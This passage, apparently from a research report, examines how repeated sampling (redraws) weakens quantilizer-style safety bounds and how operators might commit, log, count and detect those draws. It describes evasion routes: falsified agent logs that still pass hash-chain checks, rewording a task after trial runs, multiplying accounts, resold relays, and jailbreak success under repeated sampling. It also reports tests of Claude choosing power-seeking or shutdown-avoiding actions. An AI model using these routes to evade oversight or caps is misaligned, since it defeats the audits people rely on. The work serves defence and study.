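Replay shows that an output matches its declared seed, but not where the seed came from. An operator could try 1,000 seeds, declare the best one and still pass. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore explicitly assumes honest seeds. It requires a trusted generator to create each seed and tie it to the request, and retries to be "bounded and auditable". The commitment and beacon are one way to meet that assumption.

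Another method compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal activations. It can detect a substituted low-precision model from as few as two tokens. It can't show that the provider sampled the text honestly, because a provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and produce valid fingerprints.

Cryptographic proofs can let a checker verify an output without access to the weights. *Sable* (2026) defines a proof that an output follows exactly from committed weights, an input and the sampling randomness. A single-draw commitment needs this proof, with the randomness taken from a beacon. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), designed for production services, fixes the visible response before choosing a random sample of the computation to check.

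Such proofs can be slow or incomplete. Lim and Yong divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-2 into 163 pieces and proved five of them, which took 21 minutes. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. The system always proves the first and last pieces, and it chose the other three at random from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 was wrong, the proof had a 1.9% chance of covering it. Their system also always takes the top-scoring token, so it doesn't yet cover random draws.

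### Logging the draws that nobody used

An operator that allows redraws can log them instead of trying to prove that none took place. Each entry must let an auditor count the draws for a task and check how each one was produced.

| Log entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the task and any parent task | Group redraws and subagents' draws with the original task |
| Sequence number and time | Find gaps and reconstruct the order |
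| Model version, base distribution, utility estimate and q | Recalculate the risk bound |
| Seed and its source | Replay the draw |
| Salted hash and encrypted copy of the output | Confirm what the system produced |
| Whether someone used the draw, and who decided | Identify the selector |
| Hash of the previous entry | Detect changes and deletions |

The last field turns the log into a hash chain. If someone changes or removes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. However, an operator that controls the whole log can alter an entry and recompute every later hash. Independent witnesses expose this by keeping copies of the latest hash at regular intervals, which a rewritten chain won't match. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique from early digital timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. *A Black Box for Agentic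 Processes* (2026) warns that users must still trust the operator if the log stays entirely within the operator's systems.

Even witnesses can't reveal a draw that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves this for a model in which an agent's operator can leave actions out of its own records. If the independent records would look the same with or without a violation, no sound rule can establish that every action complied. Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the hashes don't change this, because they protect only the entries the operator submits.

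In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with real agent software. They made one program keep a hash chain while falsifying its own record as it ran, leaving out a model reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

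An agent's software can discard draws without recording them, even when nobody is trying to hide them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the unmodified software rejected the reply, asked for another and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The rejected replies were in effect discarded draws. In one set of runs, 19 of 28 records were missing tool calls that the model had made, for this or a similar reason.

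Dai and colleagues compared the agent's own record with a second one, kept outside the agent's software, that captured everything passing between the software and the model. This comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models that read only the agent's own record did much worse. The one that caught the most alterations, 85%, also flagged 42% of the unaltered records.

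The count should therefore come from a point that every draw must pass through. For example, an independent server could supply the random number for each draw and count the numbers it issues. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which a separate trusted system holds the key that generates the randomness. If the log shows three draws for a task but the server issued seven numbers, the auditor should assume seven draws.

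### Correcting the risk bound

The auditor can then set n in the bound P(a) ≤ n · D(a)/q to the actual number of draws instead of the claimed 1. In the earlier example, a single draw produces the harmful action at most one time in 10,000. If the log contains 40 draws, the bound rises to one in 250, and the task has used 40 times as much of the shared risk budget as the operator reported.

If the log might be missing entries, its count is only a minimum, and the corrected figure is no longer a reliable upper limit. Spot checks can also miss extra draws. If an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen tasks and finds one draw in each, up to about 1% of all tasks could still involve redraws, at 95% confidence. If that 1% had 1,000 draws each, the average across the deployment would be about 11 draws per task.

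Storing hashes takes much less space than storing full texts. NoCherry's commitments take about 67 bytes per item, so a billion draws a day would need 67 gigabytes of storage daily, while full texts of 2,000 characters each would need about two terabytes. The operator could save space by keeping only the seeds and inputs, but replay would then depend on keeping every old model version available.

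Discarded draws may be harmful or contain private information. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that erases its encrypted contents after a set period but keeps the hashes. An auditor can then still verify the chain and count the draws, but can no longer inspect them. Anyone who can read the discarded draws can choose one and use it, so the agent and the product team should have no access from the start, while an outside auditor should be able to decrypt selected entries.

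A single-draw commitment lets the recipient reject an output that lacks proof before acting on it, whereas a log usually reveals the selection afterwards. That may be enough for a biased hiring decision that someone can reverse, but not for an irreversible action.

According to Zhao and colleagues, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic event logs from December 2027 for listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a system drew only once.

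### Finding selection in the outputs alone

An auditor without a log may still be able to use the kept outputs to detect selection. For each output, the auditor calculates the share of the acceptable set's probability that belongs to options with lower estimated utility, which gives a rank between 0 and 1. The auditor breaks ties in estimated utility at random.

Honest draws have uniformly distributed ranks with a mean of 0.5. If a selector keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, the kept rank is below x only when all n ranks are below x, which has probability xⁿ. The kept rank therefore has a mean of n/(n + 1), which is 5/6, or about 0.83, for the best of five.

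With 20 honest outputs, the average rank has a standard deviation of about 0.065. An auditor who raises an alarm when the average exceeds 0.70 would wrongly accuse an honest operator about once in 1,000 audits. If an operator always kept the best of five draws, the average would be near 0.83, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the test would almost never miss the selection.

Weaker selection takes more outputs to detect. With a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, the auditor needs about 40 outputs to catch someone who always keeps the better of two draws. Catching someone who keeps the best of five draws in only one task out of 10 takes about 1,200 outputs, or about 120,000 if they do so in only one task out of 100.

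Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, use the same principle to detect providers that secretly substitute a different model. They send each prompt to the provider once and to a trusted copy many times, rank the provider's answer among the copy's answers, and test whether the ranks are spread evenly. This test can also reveal redraws that a check of the mean would miss. If someone always keeps the middle-ranked of three draws, the mean rank is still 0.5, but the ranks cluster around the middle.

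The test fails if the selector uses a criterion unrelated to estimated utility. A user who keeps the friendliest of five drafts may leave the ranks uniform, and so may an attacker who redraws until one particular harmful action appears. The auditor can rank the outputs by other measures, such as the operator's profit, but has to guess which one the selector used. A selector who knows the test can also choose outputs so that the ranks stay uniform.

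The auditor also needs a trustworthy description of the acceptable set. An operator who supplies the description could leave out low-scoring options to make the selected outputs' ranks look ordinary. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the outputs with draws from a trusted copy of the model, but this again requires access to the model.

### Draws outside the protocol

No protocol can count draws made outside it, so someone with another copy of the model can draw privately as often as they like. If the result is a text, they can use it without proof, because nobody can require a receipt for every paragraph. Rules for actions are easier to enforce, because whoever carries out the action can demand proof. A bank, for example, could refuse any payment from an AI agent without a valid single-draw receipt.

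Trial runs before the commitment are also invisible. The selector can't use them to predict the official draw, because the beacon value doesn't exist yet, but can learn what the acceptable set contains and how often each kind of result comes up, then decide whether to submit the task.

The selector can also use trial runs to rewrite the task. If a trial run produces a plan the selector likes, they may be able to narrow the task description until that plan is the only acceptable option, so the official first draw is certain to return it. Every receipt is valid, n really is 1, and the rank test detects nothing because there is only one option to rank. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limit of NoCherry, which can show that a sample came fairly from the committed dataset but not that the owner committed the right dataset. An operator can reduce this risk by having someone without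 access to the model write and register the task, though that person may describe it badly.

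## Laboratory measurements of repeated sampling and reproducible output

The n/q bound limits how much likelier redraws can make a harmful output, but an operator setting a cap also needs to know how fast rare outputs appear in practice. Researchers have measured this in language models, along with whether a model can return the same output twice, as a fixed seed requires. Nearly all of these experiments sampled directly from ordinary models. Only Carey's 2019 experiments used quantilizers, and they didn't test redraws.

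### How fast a rare output appears

If each independent draw produces a given output with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in k draws shrinks exponentially with k. With p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 draws, 0.7% after 500 and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

Earlier studies that averaged the success rate over whole test sets found slower progress. The negative logarithm of that average fell as a power law, a·k^(−b), where k is the number of draws per problem and a and b are constants. Once the average is close to 1, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems without a success. With b = 0.5, halving that share always takes four times as many draws. By contrast, on a single problem with a 1% success rate, another 69 draws halve the chance of having no success.

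Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can hold at once. They reanalyzed attempts by Pythia, a family of open language models, at 128 math problems, and data from 159 prompts that test whether versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B refuse harmful requests. On each problem and prompt, the chance of at least one success approached certainty exponentially as draws increased. The average across problems or prompts rose more slowly because a small fraction had extremely low single-draw success rates. After 1,000 draws, nearly every problem with a 1% rate has had a success, and the problems still unsolved mostly have rates around one in 1,000 or lower.

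If single-draw success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, the average chance of no success in k draws is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine draws and 1% after 99. If every problem instead had a success rate of 50%, that chance would be 0.2% after nine draws.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of single-draw rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and, under mild conditions, only if it is. With b = 0.5, a tenth as many problems have rates below one in 10,000 as have rates below one in 100. Very rare outputs therefore keep appearing long after a tester has seen the common ones.

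Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its average rose faster than any power law because every prompt produced a harmful answer within the permitted number of attempts, leaving no highly resistant prompts to slow the rise.

The lowest rates are also the hardest to measure. Ten thousand draws per prompt are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a million from zero. Schaeffer and colleagues count the prompts whose rates fall below the measurable limit and fit a curve that places the same number there. On artificial data where the power law's exponent was known, this method estimated it with about a tenth of the usual relative error.

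The exponential pattern for a single problem applies to any system with independent draws and a fixed rate, including a quantilizer. The power law may not hold for a quantilizer, because it depends on how rates vary across tasks. A quantilizer can multiply a harmful action's rate by up to 1/q on one task and cut it to zero on another, and these experiments didn't measure how that changes the variation in rates across tasks.

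### A cap set from an average

Suppose an operator tests two prompts. Prompt A produces a harmful output in 1% of draws, and prompt B in one draw in a million. The operator will tolerate a 5% chance of a harmful output per task.

| Draws | Chance with prompt A | Chance with prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.001% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% | 31.7% |
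| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 100% | 63% | 81.6% |

The average chance of a harmful output stays below 5% for up to ten draws, so the operator might set the cap at ten. But at that cap, prompt A has a 9.6% chance of producing a harmful output. Keeping prompt A below 5% requires a cap of five, while prompt B would stay below 5% for about 51,000 draws. An attacker who knows which prompt is weaker will always use prompt A, so the average understates the attacker's chances.

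The average also barely changes between 1,000 and 10,000 draws, although prompt B's risk rises tenfold. A tester who saw only the average over that range might conclude that further draws add almost no risk.

A shared risk budget can use an average, because expected harms add up, but the operator has to weight each task by its number of draws. Suppose each draw carries a 1% risk on prompt A and none on prompt B. The average risk per draw is 0.5% if users draw equally often on both prompts, but 0.9% if nine out of ten draws go to prompt A. A test that samples both prompts equally often would estimate about 0.5% in either case.

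### One answer compared with 100

Many safety tests record a single answer to each request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared this with recording 100 answers to each request. They sent 50 harmful requests, without rewording them, to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older and fairly small open model, and used the default temperature of the software that ran it. Three automatic checks judged whether the model had failed to refuse, and a request counted as a failure if any answer to it failed the check.

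| Automatic check | Failures with one answer | Failures with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for listed refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 model applying written criteria | 0% | 50% |

An informal manual review put the figure for 100 answers at about 42%.

A test that draws one answer per request can find no failures even when repeated draws fail at these rates. If every request had the same failure rate per draw, a 50% chance of at least one failure in 100 draws would imply a rate of about 0.7%. A test with one answer to each of 50 requests would then find no failures 71% of the time. Real rates vary between requests, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why one refusal is weak evidence about the next 99 draws.

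Some of the increase comes from errors in the checks. A check that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers will flag at least one answer to 63% of harmless requests if it is run on 100 answers to each. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent answers that contained words from the request. A check that only tests whether refusal phrases are absent can count such answers as harmful. They did not determine how much of the increase came from answers that would help someone cause harm. They also didn't repeat the whole experiment or independently validate the Qwen3 check, and the rates are weak evidence about larger or newer models.

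The study's listed settings include a seed of 0, but the model's answers to the same request still varied. An auditor therefore can't treat a listed seed as proof that repeating a request will return the first answer again.

### Forecasting rare outputs in a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, tried to predict failures at the larger scale. Their method has four steps:

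1. Collect test requests from the same source as the requests expected after release.
2. For each request, calculate the probability that the model produces the unwanted output, even if it would normally refuse.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve to how they rise as the number of requests grows.
4. Extend the curve to the size of the deployment.

The curve is based on the assumption that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power law in the number of requests. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one in 100,000,000 chance of producing the output and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros in the odds has halved from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 100 chance and the riskiest of 100,000 has a one in 10 chance. A failure that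 looked negligible in testing can therefore become likely for some request after release.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Claude, using requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They compared it with a simpler forecast that fits one standard curve to all the test requests instead of concentrating on the riskiest. The table shows the typical factor by which each forecast was off.

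| Quantity forecast | Their method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest request | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one unwanted output, from 1,000 test requests | About 20 | About 300 |

Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the riskiest request's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler forecast. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a deployment look safer than it is.

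For a shared risk budget, the most important quantity is the chance of at least one unwanted output across all requests. This can be high even if no single request is especially risky. If 500,000 requests each have a one in a million chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one is 39%. The budget also needs a wide margin for forecasting errors, because an operator who forecasts a total risk of one in 1,000 and is too low by a factor of 20 would face a risk of one in 50.

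The second step could help an operator estimate a base cost that is too small to observe. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so an operator can calculate the chance of a specific harmful output without waiting for it to appear. If the base distribution is a model of careful people, the operator could calculate D(a) this way for an action written as text. The result would be the model's estimate, which may differ from the probability that careful people would take that action.

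Most harms can take many forms, and calculating the probability of one wording misses the others. When Jones and colleagues looked for any useful answer instead of one exact text, they had to draw at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 requests. With so few outputs, they couldn't directly measure rates much below one in 100, or one in 500 where they drew more. Forecasts from these samples were right three-quarters of the time about whether the riskiest request would have more than a 50% chance of getting a useful answer.

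The researchers also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet without trying to provoke particular actions. They gave it 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as acting as a sales or medical assistant, then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that action were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what an agent does in open-ended work.

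All of these forecasts assume that requests after release resemble those in the test, which is not true when an attacker learns from earlier answers. The largest simulated deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test set, while real ones may be a million times larger. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk. An operator could use that estimate to revise the base cost.

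### Keeping the highest-scoring draw

A selector who wants good results can still cause harm by trusting a faulty score. An invented example shows how best-of-n selection reaches the "hacking threshold", the point beyond which more selection lowers true quality. It also shows how redraws would affect a quantilizer.

Suppose 99% of a model's answers have a true quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the scorer rates them correctly. The other 1% are worthless (quality 0), but the scorer rates them above all the rest. If any of the n draws is worthless, the selector keeps a worthless answer. The average quality of the kept answer is therefore 0.99^n × 100n/(n + 1).

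| Draws | Average quality, drawing from the model | Average quality, drawing from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 79.2 | 58.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 36.2 | Practically 0 |

Selecting among draws from the model helps at first because it filters out poor answers. Beyond about ten draws, the growing chance of a worthless answer outweighs this benefit. If only one answer in 10,000 were worthless, this would happen at about 100 draws.

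The quantilizer already does most of the useful filtering. Its top tenth contains all the worthless answers, so a single draw returns one 10% of the time, but the other answers are good enough to keep average quality at 85.9. Each redraw lowers that average. The highest-scoring of ten quantilizer draws is about as bad, on average, as the highest-scoring of 100 draws from the model. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would return only worthless answers, even on its first draw.

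The experimental evidence is more limited than the theory. Ma and colleagues' image searches are one case, and the October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues is a rough parallel for text. In the text study, a separate scoring model picked one of 100 answers to each request, and the classifier judged that answer. The classifier counted 80% of requests as failures, while the Qwen3 check counted only 50%. Someone who used the classifier to select answers could therefore end up with ones that only looked harmful. The scorer's errors would frustrate someone seeking harmful help here, whereas in the invented example they hurt someone seeking good answers. The study didn't measure quality at different values of n, so it can't show where a turning point lies.

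### Carey's quantilizer experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in 2019. In each, the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted, and a maximizer exploited the difference.

| Task | What the score rewarded | What the maximizer did | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | Being far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
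| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely | 380 |

The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. In Hopper, only the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract reports only that quantilization outperformed the baselines.

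The pattern also doesn't match the theory. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where the quantilizer has a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only reduce the true score. Small samples may have contributed, since the best 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

Carey trained each quantilizer five times with different seeds but didn't let a selector choose among the results, so the experiments provide no evidence on how redraws affect a quantilizer. Researchers could test this directly by training many policies from the same top fraction, keeping the one with the highest score, and measuring how performance on the designer's real goal falls as the number of policies grows. The three tasks would suit this test well because the real goal is known and the maximizer's failure is easy to recognize.

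### Whether identical settings give identical output

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a figure of 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs, which comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025. The researchers asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

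The cause is how computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the computer can't store 0.1 alongside such a large number. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, that slight change can affect which one the model picks.

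Thinking Machines Lab found that identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because the number of requests a server handles at once varies. The server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions, which can change the result. Parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order are a common explanation but not the main cause. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but each user sees only their own request, and the number of other requests changes from moment to moment.

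Someone who repeats a prompt at temperature zero may therefore get several outputs to choose from. They can't select one directly, but they can try again when the server is busier or quieter. Nobody has set the probabilities of this variation or compared them with a trusted base distribution, so it isn't the kind of random draw the safety proofs require. The Feynman test shows that answers can vary, but it didn't measure how often such variation would turn an agent's safe action into a harmful one.

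Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the parts of the software that add numbers so that the order of addition doesn't depend on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement.

Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced this slowdown within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with two of SGLang's three main options, compared with about 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. In tests of 50 trials each, SGLang's ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

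SGLang's version also works above temperature zero, because it uses the same kind of seeded sampling that Karvonen and colleagues' method checks. Different seeds still give varied outputs, but the same input and seed always give the same output, as a frozen random draw requires.

The first release didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and splitting a model across more than two processors could bring the variation back. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research because of the slowdown. An operator who only needs to handle exact repeats of a request can avoid the slowdown by storing the first output and returning it again. Reproducible computation is more useful when an auditor has to check that a stored output came from the declared seed.

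### What providers let users set

Commercial providers promise less reproducible output than these laboratory systems achieve. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, but in its documentation it promises only a "best effort" to repeat an output. Each response includes a code that identifies the server configuration, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, the other settings and this code all match, outputs should mostly be identical. Microsoft offers the same kind of setting and warns that some variation is still not uncommon even when all of these match.

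OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports that the company has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one, though this is a user's account, not a company announcement. For Google's models, documentation from the software company LangChain describes a seed that also works on a best-effort basis and is random by default.

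These settings serve developers who want consistent results, and they let the user choose the seed. A provider that wanted to limit redraws would have to set the seed itself and reject any value the user supplies.

Anthropic has been removing different controls, namely temperature and two settings that restrict a model to its most likely tokens, top_p and top_k. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic told developers to set either temperature or top_p, but not both. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), using any of the three settings with Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, can return an error. For the current Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* directs developers to omit all three, and some values return an error. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them.

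Raising the temperature can increase a rare output's probability as much as many redraws would. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1% at temperature 1. Temperature 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the rare token's probability to about 3.1%. One draw at temperature 2 is about as likely to produce that token as 31 draws at temperature 1. An operator who counts draws but lets users set the temperature would miss this increase.

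Having fewer settings does not necessarily reduce the number of draws. Anthropic offers developers an option that automatically sends many of the requests Claude Fable 5.2 declines to another Claude model. The second model's answer is a redraw from a different distribution, so a sampling budget would have to count it using that model's risk. Anthropic also observed that, at higher effort settings, Claude Fable 5.2 started subagents to review its own coding work. If such a review leads the model to replace its first version, that version is a discarded draw, even though the user made only one request.

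## Records of usage limits in AI services

AI providers already limit how much customers can use their models, and their experience gives some idea of how well limits on redraws would hold up. The evidence comes from company documentation, government warnings and news reports. None of it involves a quantilizer, and providers set these limits mainly to manage capacity, spending and abuse, not to protect a random choice.

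### What a provider can count

A provider that wants to cap the draws for each task has to count something it can observe, but no available unit of counting includes every draw.

| Unit | How extra draws escape the count | How the count can hurt honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One request can ask for ten alternatives | An agent may need hundreds of requests for one task |
| Tokens | A user can stop an answer after one sentence and start another | A single long document may use up the allowance |
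| Tasks | A reworded task can look new | Two different tasks can look the same |
| Accounts | One person can hold several | Colleagues who share an account share its allowance |
| Organizations | One person can register several companies | One heavy user can use up everyone's allowance |

Providers mostly count requests and tokens across a whole organization. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes limits for organizations and the projects within them, but not for individual users. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes limits for workspaces per second, per minute and per month. Under these counts, a customer who sends the same request 1,000 times looks much like one who sends 1,000 different requests of the same length.

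### Rate limits and lifetime caps

A rate limit restricts how fast a customer can draw but, unlike a lifetime cap, doesn't limit the total number of draws. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives the example of a limit of 60 requests per minute, which the system might enforce as one per second. At that speed, a customer reaches the thousandth draw in about 17 minutes. A selector who wants an action with a one in 10,000 chance per draw has a better than even chance of getting it within two hours.

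A lifetime cap of 1,000 draws would keep that selector's chance at 9.5%, however long they waited. If the cap reset every month, the chance would reach 70% over a year.

When a customer exceeds a rate limit, Anthropic's system returns an error that includes how long to wait before trying again. This delay only postpones repeated draws unless someone is monitoring usage, in which case it can give the operator time to notice an unusual pattern and step in.

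Anthropic's rate limits refill continuously up to a maximum, so a customer who sends nothing for a week can't save up a week's worth of requests. A shared risk budget could use the same rule to stop an agent from saving up its allowance, but it would also need a cap on total use, since the allowance keeps refilling.

Monthly spending caps come closest to limiting the total number of draws. Anthropic sets one for each of its three standard customer tiers, and OpenAI approves a monthly usage limit for each organization. But these caps limit spending rather than draws, and they reset every month. If a draw costs one cent, a $500 cap allows 50,000 draws a month, and if the price halves, it allows 100,000.

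### Limits that grow with use

Anthropic's documentation says its limits reduce accidental overspending and distribute resources fairly. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Rate limits* said the purpose was to reduce misuse and manage capacity. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, avoid overload and keep access fair.

Because of these purposes, limits tend to rise for customers who use the service most. Anthropic starts new customers on lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and raises those limits automatically as customers build a history of use. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones. Anthropic has also announced higher usage limits together with a deal for more computing capacity from SpaceX.

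This makes sense for a company worried about unpaid bills and overloaded servers. It doesn't suit a risk budget, because a customer's thousandth draw from a quantilizer carries the same risk as the first, even if the previous 999 were harmless. Mistral AI also lets customers raise their own spending limits. That is reasonable for controlling costs, but the same rule applied to redraws would let a selector set their own cap.

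### How accounts multiply a cap

If each account may make m draws and a selector controls A accounts, the selector has m × A draws. The bound on any action a becomes

P(a) ≤ m · A · D(a)/q

For an action with a one in 10,000 chance per draw, a selector who wants it gets it at least once with these probabilities:

| Accounts | 1 draw each | 10 draws each | 100 draws each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
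| 100 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 24,000 | 91% | Practically 100% | Practically 100% |

With 24,000 accounts, even the strictest cap barely helps. The calculation assumes that each account gets an independent draw, which would not be true if all accounts shared one fixed seed.

Draws can multiply in the same way inside one organization. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, an organization can create up to 2,000 projects by default. An operator that allowed ten draws per project, with no organization-wide limit, would allow up to 20,000. OpenAI's rate limits can apply to the organization as well as the project, which prevents this.

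### Millions of requests through fraudulent accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies were allegedly doing this for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

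The three companies averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Moonshot's average must have been much higher, at more than 3,400, since Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts. With a lifetime cap of 100 exchanges per account, the three companies would have needed at least 160,000 accounts for the same volume. That would have made the campaigns more expensive, though possibly still worthwhile for a company training a competing model.

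On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including these three. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies described millions of requests since at least late 2024, which the companies allegedly spread over pools of premium accounts to avoid usage limits. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Moonshot allegedly used 18 different US models. A provider that counts only its own requests would not see the same customer's requests to other providers.

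Press coverage of the agencies' warning doesn't include a total number of accounts, so Anthropic's figures remain the most specific. The company compiled them itself, and they leave out any accounts it failed to connect to the campaigns. China's Commerce Ministry called the US government's accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

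If someone used 16 million draws on a task with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful action, that action would occur about 1,600 times on average. But distillers collect useful answers to many questions, while a selector draws repeatedly on one question to find the best answer. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that volume limits don't stop a well-funded customer, but only indirect evidence about a limit on draws per task. A per-task limit would also have been hard to apply, because Anthropic describes variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts.

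### Resold access

A selector can use accounts that someone else created. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Over eight days, the security company Team Cymru first confirmed 10,867 servers that relay such requests. It had found more than 80,000 by the time Help Net Security published *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026).

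The provider sees the relay but not the people using it. In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru observed connections from over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. One relay may therefore hide about that many customers, although an address isn't necessarily a person.

When a reseller relays customers' requests through shared accounts, counting redraws by account can miss real redraws or register ones that never happened. Suppose a reseller has 20 accounts and 200 customers, and spreads each customer's requests evenly over the accounts. A customer who makes 100 redraws adds only five to each account's count, which is below a cap of ten. If all 200 customers draw once, each account reaches the cap even though nobody has redrawn.

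Counting organizations is harder to defeat, but not impossible. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* repeats a South Korean press report that some resellers set up shell companies to sign business contracts. This evidence is third-hand and doesn't show how common the practice is.

Resold access also reaches people who want to cause harm. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." The NCSC said that these agents search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. An attacker with such an agent could make thousands of attempts without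 tiring, so a cap can't rely on people giving up.

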